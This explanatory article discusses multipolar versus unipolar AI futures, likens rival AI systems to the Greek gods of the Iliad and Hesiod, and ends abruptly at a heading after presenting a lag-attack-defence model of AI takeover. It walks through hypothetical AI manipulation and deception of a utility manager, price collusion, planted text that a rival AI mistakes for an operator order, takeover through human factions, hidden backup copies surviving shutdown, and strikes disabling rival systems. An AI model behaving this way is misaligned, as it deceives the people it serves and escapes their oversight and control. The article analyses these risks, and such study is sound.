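# Competing AI systems that manipulate people and each other, and the comparison with the Greek gods

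## What it means for several AI systems to compete for influence

AI systems compete for influence when several advanced systems with different goals, none able to overpower the rest, each try to shape what people and the other systems believe and do. The idea comes from writers on the long-run future of AI, who ask whether one system will end up controlling the world or many will share it. Some of them compare the shared world to that of the Greek gods, who quarrel and use mortals against each other. Much of the field's small technical vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and some of the terms are easy to misread.

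### The basic terms

In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, or one group that controls it, holds decisive power over the future. For example, the outcome would be unipolar if one company's system could shut down every competing project and nobody could shut it down. In a multipolar outcome, several systems of comparable power persist, competing and cooperating. For example, four systems from four developers might each run banks and factories, and each be able to hurt the others but not eliminate them. Katja Grace (2015) used a looser definition in *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's work. She defined a multipolar outcome as any situation in which no single agent takes over the world, which also covers a world with one very strong system that several weaker ones can restrain.

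Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined his term "singleton" as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton may contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might go almost unnoticed, guaranteeing security and little else. A dozen rival AI systems that agreed on a treaty and built the means to enforce it would therefore form a singleton, even though none of them had defeated the others.

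A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on what rivals have. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A kingdom that alone had rifles and radios could perhaps have conquered all the others then, but every army has them now. Similarly, an AI system that would have overwhelmed an unprepared world may have no decisive advantage over rival systems that are only slightly worse.

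Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, so that each gain helps produce the next. For example, a model that writes faster training software lets its developer train a better model sooner, and the better model writes even faster software. The process counts as recursive at any speed. If each cycle takes a year, competitors have a year to follow.

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals that its developers, or people in general, intend, and misaligned if it does not. Suppose a company tells its customer-service system to reduce complaints. The system is aligned if it solves customers' problems and misaligned if it hides the complaints form. A system can also be aligned with its developer but not with people in general, for example if it faithfully helps the developer mislead the public.

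### How the single winner became the usual assumption

In the 2005 note, which wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Part of his evidence was the historical shift from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, then to city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a central power, and he thought that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) could stop others from catching up. But he noted that cryptography makes central control harder. His hypothesis has no date and covers peaceful federation as well as conquest, so it is much weaker than a forecast that one AI system will defeat the rest.

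Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated that narrower forecast in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether one AI could suddenly leave everything else behind. Yudkowsky credited the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good and defended a sharp version of it under the nickname "foom". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, as quoted in the summary *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's retelling in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He doubted that a small team with tiny resources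 would find one big innovation in AI design and race ahead of the world, a scenario that *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces in Hanson's later words.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a skilled team that built computer tools to help it build better ones, which looks like the ideal start for a runaway loop. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the main variable, which is how far a competitor's output feeds back into its own design. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from near powerlessness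 to overwhelming power at under 1%, and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%. Today's developers train their systems on data instead of coding them by hand, so these estimates do not carry over, but the disagreement about feedback still applies.

Yudkowsky also thought a singleton was something to hope for, provided it was a good one. He thought a world of many powers, each physically able to attack the others, would waste resources on defence and on races to seize more. Hanson worried about the fight that creating a singleton might require. He also pointed out that any technology can become winner-take-all if everyone expects everyone else to treat it that way, and he asked for a further reason to think AI was special.

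*Superintelligence* brought these questions, and the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", to a much larger readership. The book gave little space to multipolar outcomes. Grace warned her reading group that this probably did not reflect any wider consensus, and named Hanson as perhaps the loudest dissenter. The phrase still spread, and a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recalls that learning it made Silicon Valley's attitude to AI easier to understand. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that the case for an American race against China presupposes that some AI technology could give a superpower such an advantage, although the people who make that case rarely use the term.

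The view that several AI systems would last returned as more companies entered the industry. When one developer seemed years ahead, it was natural to picture a single winner. Once several companies were releasing comparable systems within months of one another, more writers began to assume that several would last. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the single-winner view also predicts a close race, at least until somebody wins. People who believe the winner will take everything have a strong reason to compete.

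### A few rivals or a vast population

"Several systems" can mean three or three hundred million, and the two cases need different methods of analysis. In an oligopoly, where there are only a few rivals, each can watch the others and has to guess how they will respond to its actions. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits this case well. Suppose one of three systems considers cutting another off from a shared data centre. Whether it benefits depends on which side the third system takes, which may depend on promises made long before.

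In a population of many millions of AI systems, most of them copies or descendants of earlier ones, no single system's plan has much effect. The outcome depends on which kinds of system spread, which can be studied with tools from economics and evolutionary theory. Bostrom takes up this question in his eleventh chapter, and Grace lays out the steps of the argument. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and the law protects property, wages fall towards the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and the owners of capital collect the income. If new systems also draw on a common pool of resources when created, the kinds that multiply fastest come to dominate, and the population grows until resources run short. The solution is to make "parents" provide for their offspring from their own resources.

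Selection can work on influence in the same way. If users keep companion programs that flatter them and delete those that do not, developers will build more programs that flatter, and manipulation will become common without any system or company having planned it.

An oligopoly of AI systems can be hard to distinguish from a population of them. Four models, each with millions of copies running, form an oligopoly if the copies of each model act together, and a population if the copies act independently.

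### Who the competitors are

A model is a trained program, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. Two copies share the dispositions their training produced, but they may work for opposite sides of the same lawsuit. They count as two competitors as long as each serves its client, but as one if their training gave them a common goal that they put above their clients' instructions.

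Many writers focus on the organisations behind the models. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sorts futures by nation, and in its first unipolar story a nuclear-armed state reaches superintelligence in secret. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise treats the United States and China as the main contestants and expects their race to intensify. Companies are weaker candidates for world domination. In the discussion under an earlier post from the reading group, Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to start taking the world's resources unpunished. Grace similarly remarked that the United States might have dominated the world with the first atomic bombs, but that any small group involved would have found it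 hard to do so.

Whether the world counts as multipolar depends on whether we compare companies or states. If two American companies had evenly matched systems and every other country lagged far behind, the world would be multipolar by company and close to unipolar by state. Alignment affects which level deserves attention. If every system does what its owner intends, rivalry among AI systems is rivalry among their owners, with better tools. If systems have goals that no owner intended, two systems from rival companies might cooperate against both companies. This would be a form of collusion, which is cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties.

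### Persuasion, manipulation and four routes of influence

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not. Manipulation is influence that deceives its target or bypasses the target's judgement. The two overlap when someone wins a vote by lying, but winning it with an accurate table of costs is only persuasion. A system that quietly reorders a person's news feed may manipulate that person without communicating with them. A system can also bypass a reader's judgement without deceiving them, by timing a run of true messages for the hour when the reader is tired and most likely to agree. Every human advocate also chooses which facts to present and when, and no sharp line separates such choices from manipulation.

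An invented case illustrates the four routes that influence of either kind can take. Alder and Birch, AI systems from rival companies, both schedule pumping for water utilities. Marta manages a utility whose contract for Alder is about to expire, and Birch's maker has sent her an offer.

Alder can try to influence Marta directly. It might show her accurate evidence that its schedules cut her electricity bill by a tenth. It might also wait until she has signed to tell her that a pump is failing. She can defend herself in the ordinary ways, by asking for the records or getting a second opinion.

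Alder can also try to influence Birch. The utilities share a river, so the two systems exchange forecasts of demand. Alder could propose that both keep their prices high, which would be collusion at the utilities' expense. Or it could post a false maintenance notice, so that Birch draws up a bad schedule and looks incompetent. It is less clear what "bypassing judgement" means when the target is a machine, but a plausible example is a line in a shared document that Birch mistakes for an order from its own operator. Marta may not see any of these messages.

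Alder can also turn people against Birch. It collects Birch's real mistakes, leaves out its own, and sends the list to the regulator, who suspends Birch's licence. All the power in this case belongs to the regulator. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed how much an AI system might achieve with other people's power while arguing over whether Cortés and Pizarro had a decisive advantage when a few hundred Spaniards brought down two empires. One reader objected that far more than a few hundred had fought, because local rebels joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts about AI, replied years later that an AI system would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the system advising one of them on strategy.

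Finally, Alder can influence Marta through an AI system that she trusts. She discounts anything Alder reports about itself, but her mail is summarised by another company's assistant, which has served her well for years. Alder words its report so that the summary will mention the savings but leave out the failing pump. Marta reads the two-line summary and never learns that a bidder for her contract shaped it. The assistant has not lied to her, so it would pass a test of honesty. To catch the omission, she would have to read the original report, and she bought the assistant to avoid that work.

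## What the Greek gods show about power among rivals

In the *Iliad*, Homer's epic about the war at Troy, the gods often influence people through a figure they trust. Athena gets a Trojan prince killed by appearing as his brother, and Zeus misleads an army by sending its commander a dream that looks like his most respected adviser. The gods also trade cities and conspire against their king. Several writers on AI have compared a world with many powerful systems to the Greek gods, though most mention the gods only in passing. Power in the stories is distributed much less equally than these writers usually assume.

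### Who compares AI systems to gods

The investor Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has developed the comparison further than most. In December 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he said that people who worry about AI safety think in "Abrahamic" terms. In his view, they imagine one vengeful machine god that turns everybody into paperclips (the stock example of an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit), as the God of Genesis turned Lot's wife into a pillar of salt. Srinivasan instead expected a polytheistic world in which everyone has their own AI gods and there is "war of the gods, like Zeus and Hera". He called the Greek gods the closest Western version of this idea and India a living example of it, whose culture is comfortable with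 many gods and decentralised authority. He contrasted India with China, where one government rules a whole civilisation. But he reasoned that because China insists on controlling its own versions of American technology, the world will have at least an American and a Chinese AI, and India will add more.

Srinivasan's AI gods depend on people. Engineers tend the machines as priests tend a temple, out of sight of the worshippers, who see only the hologram. He also doubted that an AI could simply take command of a crowd, because people who act on another's behalf have interests of their own, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A boss and one employee can each gain or lose from a venture, which gives four possible results. With n people there are 2^n, so a firm of ten has 1,024, and in most of those some members gain while others lose. An AI that directed a thousand people would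 have to stop each of them from defecting to pursue such a result. Drones have no interests, so an AI could control them directly. Srinivasan granted that an AI with enough robots could manage without people, but he did not expect that for a long time.

His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was less sure. He saw a significant chance that AI systems would become independent enough for their interactions with one another to drive world history. He also pointed out that anyone with a system as capable as an outstanding entrepreneur could make as many copies as they liked. Srinivasan replied that a person would still be typing the instructions, so the world would only gain a few dozen more very capable people. That reply fits the chatbots of 2023 better than AI agents, which use tools such as a browser to pursue a task over many steps without a person typing each one.

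His later essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* makes the same forecast without the Greek names. The essay is undated, but it links to a podcast on the same ideas that appears to be The a16z Show's *Balaji Srinivasan* (July 2025). Many factions have built strong models with similar abilities, so he expects a "balance of power" among combinations of people and AI. He adds that AI is having a decentralising effect, since there are many AI companies, small teams can do more than before, and good open models keep arriving. But people who expect a single winner also expect a close race, so his forecast needs a further reason why the competitors should stay evenly matched.

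Other writers on AI use "monotheism" and "polytheism" as labels for the unipolar and multipolar outcomes, without referring to the Greek gods. In online arguments about AI safety, "Zeus" can mean a system so strong that no defence against it would matter, which is the opposite of a balance of power. Some scholars of religion and design who use the term "polytheistic AI" trace the picture of a single all-powerful AI to Christian expectations about the end of history. They want different peoples, including Indigenous communities, to build systems around their own values instead of accepting one that claims to be universal. They are hardly concerned with whether those systems would be equally powerful.

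Doncaster writes in *Quantum gods* that the Greek gods' infighting "wreaked devastation on ordinary mortals", and that people invented such gods partly to escape liability for their own failings. Doncaster asks whether AI systems that talk to each other about shared tasks will cooperate or become jealous and deceitful, and whether even kind ones would care about people at all.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) uses monotheistic language to argue for a world of many powers. It claims that anything that ruled the world would have to divide itself into parts, some for different functions and some to try out rival plans. The parts would compete for resources. With no outside enemy left, nothing would force them to cooperate, and one machine's data centres on the two American coasts might end up in an armed dispute. The essay's own comparison is the tower of Babel. It also relies on results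 such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. These theorems do not show that a divided ruler must fall apart, since many states have lasted for centuries without formal proofs about themselves. Internal conflict is a better argument, and Zeus is an interesting test of it, because he has no outside enemy left by the time of the Trojan War and his family quarrels constantly.

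The comparison has no identifiable inventor. In William Gibson's novel *Count Zero* (1986), artificial intelligences appear to people as the spirits of Haitian Vodou. Among scholars, Reed (2018) argued in *A New Patheon* (the misspelling is in the published title) that thinkers and film-makers mostly picture AI as a single wrathful god, and that Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her* offers a new pantheon instead. The anthropologist Beth Singler summarises Reed's single god as all-powerful, all-knowing and present everywhere, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Theistic conceptions of artificial intelligence*. Unlike the Greek gods, the talking operating systems in *Her* do not feud with each other or fight over humanity, which they leave together.

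Two other uses of the comparison are easy to confuse with these. The gods in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* are upgraded humans. An extract imagines people buying the wisdom of Athena or the madness of Dionysus for themselves, and Kirkus Reviews quotes him as expecting us to become flawed immortals of the Greek or Hindu kind. The self-published *The Gods Are Coming* forecasts a pantheon of "Apex Intelligences" and treats ancient myths as anticipating it. This shows only that the idea circulates, not whether it is true.

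### Mortals as instruments

At the start of the *Iliad*, the Greek commander Agamemnon insults his best fighter, Achilles, who withdraws from the war and asks his mother, the sea goddess Thetis, to have Zeus make the Greeks suffer for it. Zeus agrees, and in book 2 he sends Agamemnon a false dream in the shape of Nestor, the elder whom Agamemnon respects most. The dream tells him to attack at once, because the gods have stopped disagreeing and Troy is ready to fall. Agamemnon believes the dream because it resembles Nestor, and he tells his council what it said and whom it looked like. The real Nestor knows he sent nothing, but he trusts the message because it comes from Agamemnon. He remarks that they would call the dream a lie if anyone else had told it, but the man who claims to be the best of the Greeks has seen it.

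By book 4 of the Iliad, the two armies have sworn a truce, with Zeus as witness. Athena wants the Trojans to break it. Disguised as a Trojan soldier, she tells an archer named Pandarus that Paris, the Trojan prince who started the war, will reward him for shooting the Greek king Menelaus. She may well be right about the reward. Pandarus shoots, Athena turns the arrow aside so that it only wounds Menelaus, and the truce ends. In book 5, the Greek fighter Diomedes kills Pandarus with a spear that Athena guides to his face. The Greeks blame the Trojans for the broken oath, which is justified by the evidence they have. This is the reverse of Doncaster's remark about liability, since mortals take the blame for a god's plan.

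In book 22 Achilles chases the Trojan prince Hector around the city walls. Athena appears to Hector as his favourite brother, Deiphobus, and offers to stand beside him. Hector stops running. He throws his spear, which bounces off Achilles' shield, and calls to Deiphobus for another, but nobody is there. Athena has meanwhile handed Achilles' spear back to him without Hector seeing. Hector realises that Athena has tricked him, and Achilles kills him moments later.

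The gods in these cases don't need force to get the decision they want. Agamemnon already wanted to win, Pandarus wanted gifts, and Hector did not want to fight alone. None of them could check who was speaking, whereas AI users can call the real adviser or ask for a signed message. Mortals in Homer get such a check only when a god provides one. In book 5, Athena lifts the mist from Diomedes' eyes so that he can tell gods from men. She tells him to keep clear of the other immortals but says he may wound Aphrodite, who supports Troy. A person who relies on one AI system to expose another's tricks should expect similarly selective help.

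The gods can also harm mortals by agreeing with each other. Before Pandarus shoots, Zeus suggests that the gods might leave Troy standing and let the war end. Hera, who hates the city, is furious. Zeus gives way on the condition that she not stop him when he wants to destroy a city she loves. He says that Troy is dearer to him than any other city and that its people have never let his altar go without a proper feast. Hera offers him her three favorite cities, Argos, Sparta and Mycenae, and adds that she could not protect them anyway because he is so much stronger. Nobody tells the people of these cities about the agreement, and the Trojans' generations of worship do not protect them once Zeus cares more about what he wants from Hera. Customers of two AI companies could be in the Trojans' position if the companies' systems learned to collude, for example by each leaving its own users unprotected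 from the other.

### How weaker gods handle a stronger one

Weaker gods also manipulate stronger ones. In book 14 of the Iliad, Zeus is watching the battle from Mount Ida to make sure no god helps the Greeks, and Hera decides to put him to sleep. She borrows a love charm from Aphrodite by pretending she wants to reconcile a married couple. The god Sleep is harder to persuade, because he put Zeus to sleep once before and was nearly thrown into the sea for it. He turns down a golden throne and agrees only when Hera swears to give him one of the Graces as a wife. Zeus sees Hera, wants her, and falls asleep in her arms. Poseidon then leads the Greeks forward, and Ajax knocks Hector down with a rock.

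The plot works because Zeus's strength is useless against it. AI systems can have similar weaknesses. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz described how researchers at FAR AI beat a superhuman Go-playing program with a simple strategy that any good human player would have easily beaten. Srinivasan conjectured that anyone with access to an open model's internal numbers could always find an input that breaks it. If he is right, weaker systems could keep a way of making much stronger ones fail.

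But Hera's success lasts only a few hours. Zeus wakes at the start of book 15, reminds her that he once hung her from the sky with anvils on her feet, and sends Apollo to revive Hector and drive the Greeks back. Hera never tried to weaken Zeus while he slept, so he can still undo whatever she did. Tricking a stronger rival once has lasting value only if the trickster can use that time to change the balance of power.

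In book 1 of the Iliad, Achilles reminds Thetis of a story she used to tell about a revolt against Zeus. Hera, Poseidon and Athena planned to tie him up, but Thetis fetched Briareus, a giant with a hundred hands, who sat down next to Zeus and looked so formidable that the rebels gave up. If we take the story at face value, three gods could have overpowered the king, and he kept his throne because a minor goddess brought him an ally.

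Achilles's account may not be reliable, because he wants a favour and has every incentive to make Zeus's debt sound large. The classicist Malcolm Willcock, in *Mythological Paradeigma in the Iliad* (1964), argued that Homer made the episode up to suit the speech. The list of rebels supports him, since these gods back the Greeks at Troy and reminding Zeus of their treason would help turn him against the Greeks. Laura Slatkin, in *The Power of Thetis* (1991), put more weight on Thetis herself. In a myth that the poet Pindar tells, Zeus and Poseidon both wanted to marry her until they learned that her son would be stronger than his father, so the gods married her to a mortal. Her son Achilles is therefore stronger than his father, but mortal. On Slatkin's reading, the order on Olympus is secure because the gods ensured that the one child who could have overthrown it was born mortal, and a human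 family suffers as a result.

### A king with restless subordinates

In book 8 of the Iliad, Zeus claims to be stronger than all the other gods combined, which counts against seeing Olympus as a balance of power. He calls the gods together and forbids them to help either army. If they doubt his strength, he says, they can hang a golden rope from the sky and all pull on it. They could never drag him down, but he could pull them up, along with the earth and the sea, and leave everything hanging from a peak of Olympus.

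Zeus's claim is a boast, and none of the other gods tests it. Their behaviour is better evidence of his power. Later in the same book, Hera proposes to Poseidon that all the gods who favour the Greeks join to hold Zeus back. This would be a balancing coalition, an alliance of weaker parties to restrain the strongest. It fails because Poseidon, the first god she asks, is shocked and says he would not want the rest of them to fight Zeus, who is far stronger. Hera and Athena then set out for the battlefield on their own, but turn around when Zeus threatens to smash their chariot.

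Poseidon gives the best argument for equality in book 15 of the Iliad, when Zeus orders him off the battlefield. He says that he, Zeus and Hades are brothers of equal honour who divided the world by lot. Poseidon drew the sea, Hades the underworld and Zeus the sky, while the earth and Olympus belong to all three. He says Zeus should stay in his own third and save his threats for his children. Poseidon is describing a multipolar order with agreed borders. He then leaves the battlefield, but warns that there will be a lasting feud between them if Zeus spares Troy. Zeus is relieved and says this was better for both of them, because settling the matter by force would have been hard work.

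Zeus expects to win a fight with Poseidon, but he would rather avoid one, so he has to take Poseidon's resentment into account. In Book 16 of the Iliad, he holds back even though nobody has threatened him with force. He sees that his mortal son Sarpedon is about to die and wonders whether to rescue him. Hera tells him to go ahead, but says that not all the other gods will approve and that some will want to rescue their own sons too. Zeus lets Sarpedon die. The rule that gods let doomed mortals die saves him from endless claims by his relatives, and they would stop following it if he made an exception for himself.

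Homer's Zeus is a hegemon who is stronger than any likely coalition of the other gods but still has to manage them. He is far stronger than Hera, although Srinivasan's phrase about a war between Zeus and Hera suggests two comparable powers. Hera gets her way over Troy because Zeus values peace at home more than he values the city. The AI equivalent of the *Iliad* is roughly a world in which one system could defeat all the others but finds it easier to leave them their territories. Such a world is multipolar in Katja Grace's loose sense, but hardly in the stricter one.

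Hesiod's *Theogony*, a poem from roughly Homer's time about the origin of the gods, describes how Zeus got this position. The sky god Ouranos shuts his children up inside the earth until his son Kronos castrates him with a sickle. Kronos learns that one of his own children will overthrow him, so he swallows each one at birth, but his wife hides the youngest, Zeus, and gives Kronos a stone to swallow instead. Ouranos and Kronos both try to keep power by suppressing their children, and each loses it to a son he failed to suppress.

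Zeus wins power by recruiting allies. Before the war against Kronos and the older gods, the Titans, he promises that anyone who joins him will keep their existing rights, and that those who had none under Kronos will receive some. He frees the one-eyed Cyclopes, who give him the thunderbolt. In the tenth year of the deadlocked war, he brings in Briareus and the two other hundred-handed giants, who decide it by throwing boulders. The victorious gods ask Zeus to be king, and he distributes their honours. This is Hesiod's version; in Homer, Poseidon says that the brothers drew lots for their shares. Zeus deals with the threat to his own rule only after he becomes king. His first wife, Metis, whose name means cunning, is due to bear a son who would replace him, so he swallows her before she can.

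In *The Politics of Olympus* (1989), Jenny Strauss Clay reads the longer *Homeric Hymns*, poems to individual gods, as the next stage of this history. In each hymn, a god causes or suffers a crisis that ends with a new and permanent division of rights under Zeus. On her account, the order on Olympus could still change after the great war, but the changes only rearranged the positions of the gods below Zeus.

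Hesiod's gods also have a way to enforce promises. The river goddess Styx was the first to bring her children over to Zeus's side, and he rewarded her by making her the oath of the gods. When the gods quarrel, the messenger Iris fetches water from the Styx, and each god swears over it. A god who swears falsely lies without breath or speech for a year and is barred from the others' councils and feasts for nine more. The penalty is automatic, so no court has to convict the liar. Sleep demands this oath from Hera before he will help her. AI systems have no equivalent oath, and finding a substitute is a hard problem of its own.

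Gods who do not swear by the Styx have trouble trusting each other's promises, as a comic episode in book 8 of Homer's *Odyssey* shows. The smith god Hephaestus traps his wife Aphrodite and her lover Ares in a net of unbreakable chains and demands compensation. Poseidon asks him to release Ares and promises that Ares will pay. Hephaestus sees that he can force Ares to settle only while Ares is in the net. He doesn't trust Poseidon's guarantee either, and asks what he could do to Poseidon if Ares defaulted. In Emily Wilson's translation, which *Theistic conceptions of artificial intelligence* also reprints, he says: "How could I bind you, while the gods look on?" Poseidon says that he will pay the debt himself, and Hephaestus gives in out of courtesy. Ares goes off to Thrace, and the song ends without anyone having paid.

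### What the gods want from mortals

The gods are stronger than people but still want their sacrifices. In the *Hymn to Demeter*, Hades carries off Persephone, the daughter of the harvest goddess Demeter, with Zeus's permission. Demeter cannot fight Zeus, so she stops the crops from growing. The poet says that she would have wiped out the human race and deprived the gods of their sacrifices if Zeus had not noticed. He sends Iris to call her back, then all the other gods one by one with gifts, but she refuses them all. Finally he has Hermes bring Persephone up from the underworld. Because Persephone has eaten a pomegranate seed there, they settle on a compromise in which she spends a third of each year with Hades.

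Demeter does better against Zeus than anyone else in the poems, without using force. She controls the grain supply, which the other gods cannot replace. When she withholds it, people starve, and their hunger matters to Zeus because it interrupts the offerings. She can therefore put pressure on him through mortals, who have no part in the dispute and no say in how they are used.

Aristophanes turned the idea into comedy in *Birds*, first staged in Athens in 414 BC. An Athenian called Peisetaerus persuades the birds to build a city in mid-air and stop the smoke of sacrifices from reaching heaven, so the gods go hungry. Prometheus, hiding under a parasol so that Zeus will not see him, tells Peisetaerus to hold out for Zeus's sceptre and the hand of Basileia, whose name means sovereignty. The gods send three negotiators, including Heracles, whom Peisetaerus wins over with the smell of roasting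 meat. The vote goes Peisetaerus's way, and he gets everything he asked for and becomes the new tyrant of the universe. But he has been roasting birds that rebelled against the bird democracy, so his allies may have gained little.

Srinivasan's AI gods depend on people in the same way, because they need people to power and repair them. He also suggested that Microsoft, Google and Apple could kill a rogue system by installing software on a billion devices. Peisetaerus's blockade shows that this kind of control works only if the people doing the maintenance act together. If two AI systems are rivals and the engineers of only one go on strike, the other wins. The three companies could act together much more easily than the engineers could, but then a very small group would have the power to switch AI systems off, which is hard to reconcile with the decentralised future that Srinivasan predicts.

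Homer also imagined servants that could end the gods' dependence on people. In book 18 of the *Iliad*, Hephaestus has tripods on golden wheels that roll to the gods' assembly and back by themselves. He also has golden attendants that look like young women and have minds, voices and strength. They work for him but do not pray. A god with enough of these attendants to farm, build and keep the altars would have much less to fear from Demeter, although he might still want to be worshipped. This is the same as Srinivasan's exception for an AI with plenty of robots. People therefore keep this kind of leverage for as long as they do work that machines cannot.

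### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike Zeus, an AI system can be copied, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. In Hesiod, each god's share of power stays roughly as Zeus set it, but an AI company that doubled its computing capacity might double the number of copies it had working within weeks. Copying also makes defeat harder to confirm. The defeated Titans are imprisoned under the earth, where everyone knows they are, but an AI system that had lost everywhere could come back from a single stored copy that nobody knew about.

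Nobody can retrain a god. Ares is violent throughout the *Iliad*, and the other gods plan around his character because they cannot change it. Developers, however, regularly change the dispositions of their AI systems. A system that got access to a rival's training data could try to make the rival more trusting or more inclined to agree with it. Hera never had that kind of influence. The myths do have a partial counterpart to merging AI systems. After Zeus swallows Metis, she continues to advise him from inside, and he adds her cunning to his own strength. Training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model is similar, except that the competitor's model continues to exist separately.

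The most important difference between the gods and AI systems is probably that the gods are immortal. When Diomedes wounds Ares in book 5 of the Iliad, the gods' physician heals him the same day. When the gods fight each other in books 20 and 21, Zeus watches with pleasure, and Apollo declines to fight Poseidon because mortals, who live and die like leaves, are not worth fighting over. The gods can treat war as a family quarrel because it cannot kill them. An AI system can be switched off, deleted or replaced by its operator. If such a system cared about continuing to exist, it would have more reason than Ares to avoid open conflict, but also more reason to strike first when it expected to lose.

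The comparison with the Greek gods also misleads in a subtler way, because an AI system might have no feelings about its rivals. Hera is proud and Zeus is tired of arguing with her, and their politics makes sense to us because we would feel the same way. In the short story *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025), the AI narrator complains that people cannot imagine a mind unlike their own, and observes that the gods of ancient Greece "were just like ancient Greeks". The narrator itself resents its users, distrusts rival AI agents and dreads the successor that will replace it, which supports its complaint. Real systems learn from huge quantities of human writing and may pick up something like jealousy from it. They may also compete for influence without any feelings about one another, because an owner told them to win customers. We can't learn from the myths which is the case, because all the rivals in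 them have passions.

An analogy can show that an arrangement is coherent and worth looking for. The *Iliad* describes a dominant power that could crush its rivals but mostly chooses to bargain, in enough detail that readers can recognise the same arrangement elsewhere. Without Homer, they might assume that a world has either a single ruler or a balance of equals. The poem also suggests things to check in any real case, such as whether the strongest party has to work to keep its position and whether the weaker ones control anything it needs.

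The comparison with the Greek gods doesn't show how likely competing AI systems are to manipulate people or each other. Poets kept the stories that audiences liked and had little reason to describe years when the gods left Troy alone, so the number of betrayals in Homer isn't evidence of how often powerful rivals betray each other. If Growiec's narrator is right, the myths mainly record how Greek aristocrats treated their peers, their overlords and the people beneath them. Studying aristocrats and states directly would give better evidence about rivalry among the powerful, because it would include dates and known outcomes. We would still need an argument for applying that evidence to machines, which people can copy and edit, and no Greek source provides one.

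## Models of whether one system or several would prevail

An AI system that pulled ahead of its rivals could try to disable them before they learned to protect themselves. Whether it succeeded would depend on how far behind they were, how long an attack took and how long a defence took to prepare. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein built a small mathematical model of this situation in *The Polarity Problem*. The problem is how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one power-seeking AI system of general ability exists. They posted the paper online as a draft and asked for comments, and it does not seem to have been published in a journal. As of June 2026, Goldstein's list of publications on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, did not include it, and the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page named no journal for it.

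### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has four inputs, all lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from when a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Lag time is the first system's head start, measured from the beginning of its takeoff to the beginning of the second system's. Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is the same for a defence. An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place, such as destroying every copy of it, so stealing a password would not count.

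Start a clock when the first system begins its takeoff. It can strike once its takeoff and attack times have passed. The second system starts late, so it is safe only after the lag, its own takeoff and its defence time. One system prevails if the attack comes first:

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

The model gives both systems the same takeoff time, which therefore cancels:

attack < lag + defence

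Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the lag is 10 days, an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 5. The attack is ready on day 120 and the defence on day 115, so both systems survive. If takeoff lasts two days, the attack is ready on day 22 and the defence on day 17, which leaves the same five-day margin. The inequality also favours the attacker, because a defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses by the length of the lag.

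The cancellation is surprising, since people usually expect a fast takeoff to favour a single winner. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of the takeoff matters too. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which the AI contributes most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before its nearest competitor reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

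Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree because in their model an attack succeeds whenever the target has no finished defence and fails whenever it has one, however much stronger the attacker is. But it's hard to believe that a much weaker system's defence would hold against any attack just because it was finished a day early. They accept that takeoff would matter again if strength affected the result. It would also matter if the two systems took off at different speeds. For example, if safety work slowed one down, the extra time would have the same effect as extra lag.

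### From guesses to probabilities

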